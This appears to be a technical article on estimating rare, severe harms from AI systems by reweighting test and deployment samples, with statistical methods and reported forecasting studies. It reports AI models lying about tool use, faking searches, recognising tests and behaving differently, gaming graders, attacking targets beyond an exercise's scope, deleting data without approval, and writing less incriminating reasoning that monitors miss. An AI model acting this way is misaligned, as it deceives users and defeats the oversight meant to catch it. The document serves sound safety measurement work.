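# Estimating extreme quantiles of harm from test and deployment samples under distribution shift

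## Two samples and one rare-harm quantile

An extreme quantile of harm is the level of severity that only a tiny share of a system's uses exceed, such as one in ten thousand or one in a million. Hydrologists study similar extremes in floods, and engineers in weak pieces of timber. Extreme quantiles matter for AI systems because a model may behave well in almost every conversation but be used in so many that bad ones still happen daily. A developer who wants to know how bad those will be usually has two sets of data. One is a test set built to provoke failures, which contains many severe cases, in proportions that ordinary users would never produce. The other is a sample of real use, or of a close imitation of it, which has the right proportions but very few cases of severe harm.

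Statisticians have several methods for combining two such samples, most of them developed outside AI in work on lumber strength, web revenue and rainfall. Researchers working on language models have mostly estimated how often bad outputs occur, and have studied the size of the harm less.

### Cases, severity and the tail quantile

A case is one use of the system. It consists of an input x, such as a conversation up to the user's latest message, and what the system then did. Its severity S measures how harmful the outcome was, with larger values for worse outcomes. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) compute a severity from the text of each response and estimate how often severity reaches a chosen threshold when prompts follow a stated distribution. They make the model always choose its most likely next word, so each prompt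 has exactly one response and one severity.

Deployed chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so severity has a distribution even for a fixed input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, deterministically, and to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times with random sampling.

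The test sample is drawn from P, the distribution of cases that an evaluation set produces, and the deployment sample is drawn from Q, the distribution of cases in deployment. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), developers across the industry test models on synthetic, handwritten or real prompts that they choose for being difficult, high-severity or adversarial. For example, in *XGUARD*, Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,840 prompts designed to elicit extremist content, and one of the six models they tested produced such content for 97% of them. For the deployment sample, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write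 the next reply. Failure rates in the two kinds of sample can differ by orders of magnitude.

A sample is scored if someone has measured the severity of every case in it, and unscored if only the inputs are on record. Scoring requires a response from the model under study and a grader to judge it, and sometimes the record doesn't show the harm. For example, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, because the transcripts seldom showed what the users valued or did afterward.

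The tail quantile at level ε is the severity that a deployed case exceeds with probability ε. Severity may come in steps, so the exact definition is

s_ε = the smallest s for which Q(S ≤ s) ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.0001, at most one deployed case in ten thousand is worse than s_ε. This threshold depends on both the system and the distribution of use. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts artificially, so they ask readers to treat their probabilities as controlled reference measures rather than estimates of prevalence in deployment.

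### Open and capped scales

How informative a tail quantile is depends on the scale of S. Money lost and people affected have no upper limit. Eshra and colleagues use two severities, the number of tokens (word fragments) in a response, which also has no upper limit, and a repetition score, which cannot exceed 1. Scales without an upper limit often have heavy tails, in which a few cases account for much of the total. *Semiparametric exponential families for heavy-tailed data* (Fithian and Wager, 2013) gives the example of an internet company that earns 10% of its revenue from the top 0.1% of its users.

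Much grading of AI outputs uses a capped rubric instead. The scale in *XGUARD* runs from 0 for a refusal to 4 for recruitment, logistical support or the direct planning of attacks, and the automatic judge that Angell and colleagues use gives one of five values between 0 and 1. On such a scale, increasingly extreme quantiles soon reach the top grade and stay there. Sharma and colleagues graded 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from "none" to "severe", and found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. That is slightly less than one in a thousand, so the one-in-a-thousand quantile is still below the top grade, but the one-in-ten-thousand quantile and every rarer one are "severe".

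Using larger numbers for the grades, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, would not change this, because the scale would still have a top grade. A capped rubric can support an estimate of how often the top grade occurs. A developer who wants to know how severe the worst cases are needs a scale that distinguishes harms as different in size as a wasted afternoon and a death.

### What n cases can contain

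If harm is measured on a continuous scale, the expected number of n independent deployment cases that exceed s_ε is nε. For rare harms, this number is too small for most direct approaches to work. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million, where the expected count is 0.1 and the chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. OpenAI says its own simulations are practical only for behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* stresses that even billions of samples might contain no example of still rarer failures.

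Deployment is a much larger sample than any of these. Angell and colleagues consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model is expected to produce one harmful output per day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

A sample with no exceedances still limits how common exceedances can be. If each case exceeds some level with probability p, independently of the others, then n cases contain no exceedances with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had yet to see a disastrous complication. They give 3/n as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the probability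 of such a complication after n operations without one, provided n is above 30.

By this rule, a developer needs 30,000 deployment cases with no exceedances to claim with 95% confidence that the exceedance rate is at most one in ten thousand, and 3 million to claim that it is at most one in a million. A system whose true rate was exactly one in ten thousand would get through 30,000 cases without an exceedance only one time in twenty. The rule also requires independent cases, and repeated conversations with the same persistent user are not independent.

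### A running example

Suppose severity s is a number that is at least 1 and has no upper limit, such as money lost in some unit. In the test set, its density is 1/s², so a share 1/s of cases is worse than s. In deployment, its density is 2/s³, so a share 1/s² of cases is worse than s. The developer has 2,000 scored test cases and 2,000 scored deployment cases.

| | Test sample | Deployment sample |
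|---|---|---|
| Share of cases above severity s | 1/s | 1/s² |
| Share above 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected number above 100 among 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Expected number above 1,000 among 2,000 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Typical (median) largest severity among 2,000 | about 2,900 | about 54 |

Both tails are heavy. The usual measure of heaviness is the tail index γ. The share of cases above s shrinks like s to the power −1/γ, so a larger γ means more extreme harm. Here γ is 1 in the test set and 1/2 in deployment.

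The true tail quantile in deployment is 1/√ε, which gives severity 100 at one in ten thousand and 1,000 at one in a million. Neither sample alone gives these figures. Treating the test set as if it were deployment data would give 10,000 at one in ten thousand, which is 100 times too high. The deployment sample has the right distribution, but about 82% of the time it contains no case above 100. When that happens, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.0015 on the rate of such cases, fifteen times the true rate.

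### The density ratio

What connects the two samples is the density ratio, which measures how much likelier a case is in deployment than in the test set:

w(x, s) = q(x, s) / p(x, s),

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. If every test case counts with weight w, averages over the test set become averages over deployment. In the example w = 2/s³ divided by 1/s², which is 2/s. A test case of severity 1 counts double, one of severity 2 counts once, and one of severity 100 counts as a fiftieth of a case. The 20 or so test cases above 100 have an average weight of 0.01, so together they amount to 0.2 of a deployment case. Divided by 2,000, that gives one in ten thousand, the correct rate. The deployment sample has the same expected total, 0.2, but there it means that four times in five nobody sees anything. The weighted estimate draws on about twenty observed cases. This is the attraction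 of pooling, although the gain in precision also depends on how unequal the weights are.

Weighting can only use cases that appear in the test sample, so it requires overlap, meaning that any set of cases with positive probability under Q must also have positive probability under P (Q(A) > 0 implies P(A) > 0). The example satisfies this condition because both densities are positive from 1 upwards. A deployment in which the model can send payments violates it if no test case includes a payment tool. Williams and colleagues suggest skewing a sample towards misbehaviour and then correcting for the skew, but they concede that this would not be enough for risks from new abilities that old conversations do not bring out.

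The developer does not know the ratio and has to estimate it from data, using an assumption about how deployment differs from the test set. Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the distribution of severity given the input stays the same. Then q(x, s) = q(x) p(s | x), and the ratio reduces to w = q(x)/p(x), a function of the input alone. For instance, the test set may contain far more questions about explosives than real traffic does, but the model behaves the same way on any particular question in both. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses this ratio to reweight a sample before computing a quantile, in a general setting unrelated to AI harm. The covariate shift assumption fails if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

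Under label shift, outcomes change in frequency but the inputs that accompany a given outcome stay the same, so q(x, s) = q(s) p(x | s) and w = q(s)/p(s). For example, large frauds might be rarer in deployment than in the test set but start from the same sorts of request. The ratio 2/s in the running example has this form because it depends only on severity. If the input also determined the severity exactly, the example would be a covariate shift as well, and the developer could work out the weights without scoring any deployment case.

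An exponential tilt makes an assumption about the shape of the ratio. Its logarithm is a linear combination of chosen functions of the case, the tilt functions T:

log w(x, s) = α + β·T(x, s).

The running example is a tilt with the single tilt function log s, slope β = −1 and intercept α = log 2. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022) use a version of this tilt for classification in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*. Each class has its own intercept and slopes, and the tilt functions depend on the input. Their model reduces to label shift if all the slopes are zero, and to covariate shift with a log-linear ratio if every class has the same intercept and slopes.

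A modest sample can estimate the few unknown numbers in a tilt, but most of the information about them comes from ordinary cases, and the formula then extrapolates to severities above any in the deployment sample. Suppose the true ratio followed 2/s only up to severity 50 and stayed level at 0.04 from there on. The one-in-ten-thousand quantile would then be about 400 instead of 100. Among 2,000 deployment cases, the developer should expect 1.6 above severity 50 under the level ratio and 0.8 under the original one, a difference that no test could reliably detect. Pooling therefore replaces the missing severe cases with an assumption about the ratio at the severities where the deployment sample provides the least information about it.

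### Three data situations

How the developer can learn the ratio depends on what the data include. In the first situation, the test sample is scored and deployment supplies only inputs. This is common where conversations are plentiful and grading is expensive or restricted. Maity and colleagues study this kind of data and point out that the full ratio generally can't be learned without any scored cases from the target population. Assuming covariate shift avoids this problem, because the ratio then depends only on the inputs. Their tilt model allows somewhat more to change but requires further conditions.

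In the second case, the developer also has a small scored sample from deployment, as in the running example. The general statistical literature has most to offer here. Chen and Liu (2013), in *Quantile and quantile-function estimations under density ratio model*, estimate quantiles from several samples at once, assuming that the populations differ by exponential tilts of one unspecified distribution (the density ratio model). They apply the method to lumber, where the safety of a structure may depend on the weakest few pieces and a mill may have measurements on similar products of other shapes and lengths. Fithian and Wager apply a tilt only to the tail. In their test on Facebook advertising revenue, they supplement a sample of 200,000 users from the population of interest with data on 3 million users who saw a different page layout. Neither paper concerns AI systems, but Fithian and Wager's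 problem is much like the developer's, with a smaller sample from the population that matters and a larger one from a related population.

In the third situation, the target lies beyond all the harm observed in either sample. In the running example, the tail quantile at one in a hundred million is 10,000, and the expected number of test cases above that is 0.2. There are then usually no such cases to reweight, and the estimate must come from the shape of the tail at lower severities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates in this way for language models. It takes the probability that each evaluation query elicits a given behaviour and uses extreme-value distributions, the standard models for the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows with the scale of deployment. The improvements it leaves for later include tests of whether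 those distributions fit, a model of whether the evaluation set captures the tail, and estimates of the forecasts' uncertainty.

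## How test data and deployment data differ in practice

Every method for combining test and deployment samples assumes something about how the two differ, and researchers have begun to measure that difference. Williams and colleagues used a method they call deployment simulation to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

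### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers take old conversations, cut each one off after a user message chosen uniformly at random, and have the new model write the next reply. The conversation up to the cut, called the prefix, is the input x. The model runs in an environment that imitates the real product, and an automated audit searches its replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each known kind, another language model follows fixed grading instructions to decide whether a reply counts. The share of replies it flags is the forecast of that misbehaviour's rate in deployment. After deployment, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

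Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven categories concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern dishonesty towards the user, such as inventing the results of a tool.

The sample leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may prefer temporary chats or refuse to share data, so the missing traffic could contain more severe harm than the sample. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show harm that builds up as the user and the new model respond to each other. However, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

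### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI evaluation made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This evaluation is a typical test sample, and it covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over three successive releases, the rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the evaluation's six misses were for extremism, where none of the models produced any violations on its prompts, so it could not show a change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the evaluation in 16.

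The forecast rates also tracked the real ones. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.91. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and a forecast can have a high correlation just by getting that ordering roughly right. The correlation would also be the same if every forecast were too low by the same factor. The typical size of the error is more informative. OpenAI reports a median factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

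A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues registered a test comparing the two methods on GPT-5.4, and fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. On their chosen score, which measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts, it was no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer in 8 of 11.

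| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about 3. The forecasts were also too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, and in a safety estimate, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

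All 20 categories are yes-or-no judgments, so these results measure how often something happens, not how large the harm is. If a category were defined as "severity above s", its rate would be one point on the tail. A rate that is too low by a factor of k at every severity makes the tail quantile too low by a factor of k to the power γ, where γ is the tail index. In the running example, γ is 1/2 in deployment, so a 21-fold underestimate would shrink the one-in-ten-thousand quantile by a factor of √21, or about 4.6, from 100 to about 22. With γ = 1, the quantile would be too low by the full factor of 21. The categories do not distinguish mild cases from severe ones, so it is unknown whether real errors are equally large for both.

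### Changed prefixes and unfaithful environments

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the product faithfully. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment as well as on the older ones. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves in simulation on prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) the same rate on prefixes from its own conversations, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. Then

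r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right is the prefix error. Its numerator and denominator use the same model and simulated environment but different prefixes. The second factor is the environment error, which compares simulation with reality on prefixes from the same deployment. The two errors can cancel. If old prefixes doubled the rate and the simulated environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right despite both errors.

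The prefix error resembles covariate shift, so a developer who knew the new mix of prefixes could correct the forecast by reweighting the old prefixes to match it, as long as the old and new prefixes overlap.

The environment error breaks the covariate shift assumption because the same prefix leads to a different distribution of replies in testing than in deployment. For example, a simulated search might return something that a real search would not. Weighting the prefixes cannot correct this. The assumption could still hold if the developer recorded the full state of every tool as part of x, since a different search result would then be a different input, but in practice nobody records that much.

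For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers attribute most of the problem to software that sampled replies differently from the real product, which they have since corrected. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the median environment error for this later model is down to a factor of 1.2, and that the larger errors in rare categories are mostly consistent with sampling noise. But OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for the previous model, GPT-5.5.

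The deployment distribution also changes over time. In the typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation between weeks of a single model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. A deployment sample therefore describes the weeks it came from, but the aim is to estimate Q for future weeks.

An agent's environment is the hardest to imitate, because the agent may edit files, run code and send requests hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm under study, so the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated trajectory and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the simulator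 was given the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and access to read-only network services. A judge that was guessing would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

### An older public dataset

Outside researchers have no access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. They had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in real use.

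The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by roughly a factor of 3 on average. Across all five models, 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11 in either direction. That is precise enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a harm occurs once in 10,000 replies or once in 50,000. Sheahan and Carroll also found that errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that they connect with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Inputs like those that cause trouble for agents hardly occur in these conversations, so overlap fails or nearly fails.

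GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to the one in deployment, even though WildChat dates from well before that model. The new behaviour came from the model, and ordinary old questions were enough to trigger it.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently in a test even when the test faithfully copies a user's request, because models can often tell that they are being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as behaviour that, given the same history, varies with information correlated with the evaluation. Such behaviour violates the covariate shift assumption.

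The effect of a clue that the model is being tested depends on whether the clue is part of the input. Exam-style wording is, so the model might respond to it identically in testing and deployment. The problem is then that few real users write that way, so test and deployment inputs overlap little. An implausible file system or tool response usually lies outside the recorded request, so the same x leads to different behaviour in the two settings. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates task clues from environment clues by taking tasks from its staff's real use of a coding agent and rerunning them in a test environment. If the tasks are the same, any suspicion they arouse would also arise in deployment, while suspicion aroused by the test environment would not. Telling the model that it is in deployment does not solve the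 problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), such instructions did not reliably convince models, apparently because the style of the prompts still suggested a test.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to classify each transcript as real use or a test. They also had monitors check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, both for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how it would be graded or overseen. The last column gives the range over two groups of alignment tests, one for scheming and one for gaming the grader.

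| GPT-5.2 | Real use | Deployment simulation | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

A model's awareness of being tested matters for an estimate only if it changes what the model does. A monitor scored from 0 to 100 how much reasoning about grading had affected GPT-5.2's decisions. The scores averaged 50.5 and 72.7 in the two groups of alignment tests and 0.08 in real use. The monitor was interpreting written reasoning, which may not show what caused the behaviour. Intervening on the model gives better evidence. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with recognising tests, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to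 between 1% and 9%. A developer who saw only the 0% could not have recovered the higher figure by weighting the test results.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied a period of OpenAI's o3 training during which the model's stated awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about grading accompanied both good and bad behaviour, and in one test the model considered many theories of what would earn reward while its rate of misbehaviour ended about where it began. A model may also act recklessly because it believes nothing is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises with simulated internet access. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499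 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it is right about that, the test overstates the danger, but nobody yet knows whether its attacks are limited to those cases. Awareness can therefore bias a test result in either direction, and a developer can't treat the result as a lower or an upper bound without further evidence.

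Deployment simulation reduces the problem, but less so for recent agents. In simulated coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap between it and the simulations may reflect differences between models. The measure also misses any awareness that a model doesn't state in its reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes, about another developer's model, that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware.

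### Errors made by the grader

All these rates are rates of flags, and the grader that raises the flags makes mistakes. If harm occurs with probability p, the grader catches a share t of it and wrongly flags a share f of harmless cases, the flagged rate is

t·p + f·(1 − p).

Correctly flagged cases make up most of the measured rate when a behaviour is common, but false positives can far outnumber them when the harm is rare. If the true rate p is one in ten thousand, a grader that catches every harmful case and wrongly flags one harmless case in a thousand gives a measured rate about eleven times the true one.

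Suppose the grader in the running example mistakenly gives one ordinary case in a thousand a severity above 100. Among 2,000 deployment cases, the developer should expect about 2 false exceedances and 0.2 real ones, so the estimated one-in-ten-thousand quantile would depend mostly on the scores the grader gives these misgraded cases. Pooling doesn't help if the weights depend only on the input, because the weighted test cases reproduce the deployment rate of exceedances, including false ones.

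Checking forecasts against later traffic does not expose grading errors that are equally common before and after release. Williams and colleagues apply the same graders to both samples, so such errors leave the forecast looking accurate. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise, particularly for rare behaviour.

Graders also miss some misbehaviour. Graders for dishonesty rely on the model's chain of thought, which outside evaluators usually cannot see. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Errors could also grow if a model writes less about its intentions. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. It also reports that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious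 misbehaviour in simulated coding work, but the monitor that raised those flags reads the chain of thought, so some of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

That coding simulation comes closest to measuring severity, because its monitor grades each case from 0 to 4. Of 54,218 tasks, Astra had 34 at level 3, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without approval, and none at level 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan. Taken at face value, these counts put the one-in-a-thousand quantile below level 3 and the one-in-ten-thousand quantile at level 3. The 3/n rule supports the conclusion that the one-in-ten-thousand quantile is no higher than level 3, because with no level-4 cases in 54,218 independent tasks, the rate of such cases is at most about one in 18,000 with 95% confidence. The sample is too small to show whether the one-in-100,000 quantile is level 3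 or level 4. Outside synthetic tests, the monitor has only ever assigned level 4 by mistake, and one such mistake in this sample would have raised the estimated one-in-100,000 quantile to level 4.

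## Estimation when only the test sample is scored for harm

When developers have only unscored inputs from deployment, all their severity scores come from the test sample, so they must assume how a difference in inputs affects severity. The usual assumption is covariate shift, which means that the distribution of severity for a given input is the same in testing and deployment. Tilting the joint distribution of input and severity allows that conditional distribution to change, but only in a form the developer specifies in advance.

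### Weighting test cases by their inputs

Under covariate shift, the developer can replace the severity distribution it cannot observe with the one it can:

Q(S > s) = ∫ q(x) P(S > s | x) dx = ∫ p(x) w(x) P(S > s | x) dx = E_P[w(X) · 1{S > s}].

Here w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and 1{S > s} equals 1 when a case's harm score exceeds s and 0 otherwise. The first equality holds because P(S > s | x) = Q(S > s | x) under covariate shift. The second requires overlap because it divides by p(x). The result is an average over test cases, all of which have scores, and it depends on the deployment distribution only through w.

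The developer can estimate w without estimating either density, by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart:

1. Pool the n test inputs and m deployment inputs, and fit a classifier that gives the probability c(x) that input x came from deployment.
2. Turn its odds into weights, w(x) = (n/m) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).
3. Divide each test case's weight by the sum of all n weights.
4. For any severity s, add up the normalised weights of the test cases with severity at most s. This gives the weighted distribution F(s).
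5. Report the smallest s for which F(s) ≥ 1 − ε.

Step 2 follows from Bayes' rule. In the pool, the odds that input x came from deployment are m·q(x) to n·p(x), so multiplying them by n/m gives the weight q(x)/p(x). With 2,000 test inputs and 200,000 deployment inputs, an input that is equally likely in both has odds of 100 to 1 and a weight of 1. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that a constant factor cancels when the weights are normalised, so omitting n/m does not change the quantile. Including it still helps to check the weights, because true weights average 1 over the test distribution and badly estimated ones may not.

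Tibshirani and colleagues tested classifier weights on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They shifted the inputs by a known exponential tilt and computed intervals meant to contain 90% of new outcomes. Without weights, the intervals contained 82.2%. With weights from either logistic regression or random forests, they contained 91.0%, about the same as with the true weights (90.8%). Logistic regression had an advantage because the true log ratio was linear in the inputs. The random forest sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted sample, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. The results are encouraging for moderate quantiles with a few inputs, but they are little evidence about how well the method would estimate the one-in-ten-thousand quantile of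 a chatbot's harm.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies input weights to language models, predicting a model's score on new coding prompts from its results on an existing benchmark. The justification is that, for a fixed model and metric, the expected score depends only on the distribution of prompts. The method fits a generative model to each set of prompts and divides the two probabilities to get the weights, whereas the steps above use a classifier. Unlike an average score, which draws on every prompt, a tail quantile depends on the few prompts that led to severe outcomes.

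Input weights also don't account for randomness in the model's replies. A developer who scores one reply per test input will usually miss harm that the input causes once in a thousand tries. Angell and colleagues address this separately by drawing replies to a given input from a less safe model and weighting them to estimate how often the original model would do harm. A developer could use such an estimate of P(S > s | x) in place of the single 0 or 1 for each test case, then apply the input weights as before.

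### Classifier, least-squares and KLIEP estimates

A classifier is not the only way to estimate the ratio. Least-squares importance fitting looks for the function r that minimises the average squared error E_P[(r(X) − w(X))²]. The true w is unknown, but E_P[r(X)w(X)] equals E_Q[r(X)], so apart from a constant the error is

E_P[r(X)²] − 2E_Q[r(X)],

and the developer can compute both averages from unscored inputs. If r is a linear combination of fixed functions and may go negative, the solution takes a single matrix calculation. Statisticians call this version uLSIF. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), which reweights private agencies' records for Japanese labour statistics, chose it for being fast and reliable.

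The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) instead maximises the average of log r(x) over the deployment inputs while requiring r to average 1 over the test inputs. *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (2026) describes this as maximising a likelihood, with r·p as the candidate for the deployment density. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) sets out a log-linear version, which fits an exponential tilt to the inputs. The fitted tilt gives every tilt function the same average over the weighted test inputs as over the deployment inputs. Logistic regression fits a tilt of the same form by a different criterion. More flexible classifiers can find differences that nobody thought to include as tilt functions, but *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) warns that neural networks need careful training and very large samples.

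Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, compared all three with their own method, which builds the density ratio from functions of one-dimensional projections. In one experiment they estimated the average log ratio between the joint density of two correlated Gaussian vectors and the density the vectors would have if they were independent. The correlation was 0.8 and the sample size was 5,000. The true value is known from theory, so each method's error can be measured.

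| Variables in the ratio | True average log ratio | Error, uLSIF | Error, KLIEP | Error, classifier | Error, projection pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 5.11 | 5.09 | 4.89 | 2.58 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 10.22 | 10.24 | 9.99 | 7.19 | 2.97 |

Setting every weight to 1 would give an estimate of zero, so the error would equal the true value. With 20 or 40 variables, uLSIF and KLIEP did about that badly. The classifier did better, but it was the worst of the three with 4 or 20 variables when the correlation was only 0.2. At that correlation with 4 variables, its error was 0.27, more than six times the true value of 0.04.

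The three methods performed more similarly when Wang and colleagues used the weights to adapt a regression to shifted inputs on five ordinary datasets. Classifier weights lowered the prediction error on all five, mostly by small amounts. uLSIF more than doubled the error on one dataset, from 0.28 to 0.67. None of the three methods is generally best, so a developer would be wise to fit at least two and check whether the estimated tail quantile changes.

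Text makes the problem harder, because a numerical representation of a conversation can have hundreds of dimensions. A test set of jailbreak attempts may also be so unlike ordinary traffic that a classifier separates the two almost perfectly. Researchers call such a gap a density chasm. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* notes that each sample then provides little information about the other, and lists methods that bridge the gap with a series of intermediate distributions. Those methods can improve the estimate of a ratio that exists, but they can't supply test cases of a kind the developer never collected.

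### Ratios without an upper limit

The weight w(x) is large for inputs that are common in deployment and scarce in the test set. Much of the older theory assumes that w(x) has a fixed upper limit, and recent work has relaxed this assumption.

*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) studies least-squares and logistic estimates of the density ratio that use neural networks. Both converge at close to the best possible rate even when the ratio has no upper limit, provided that large ratios are rare enough in the test distribution. This condition is fairly strict, since even two normal distributions with the same spread and different means violate it.

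To prove their guarantee for the logistic estimate, Xu and colleagues need a further condition on very small ratios and assume that every part of the test distribution also occurs in deployment. An adversarial test set could easily violate both, since it may consist largely of prompts that real users almost never send. The guarantee would then no longer apply, though logistic regression might still work. The least-squares result needs neither condition, which is a reason to run least squares as a check on the logistic estimate.

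Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, make a weaker assumption, that some moment of the ratio above the second is finite. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares deployment with a mixture of the two distributions:

φ(x) = w(x) / (αw(x) + 1 − α).

The value of φ can never exceed 1/α. Its estimate is capped a little below that limit and then converted back to a weight with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). When the weight is large, a small error in φ changes it a lot. With α = 1/2, a weight of 99 corresponds to φ = 1.98 and a weight of 49 to φ = 1.96, so an error of 1% in φ can halve the weight. The cap keeps such errors from producing enormous weights, but it also shrinks any true weight whose φ is above the cap.

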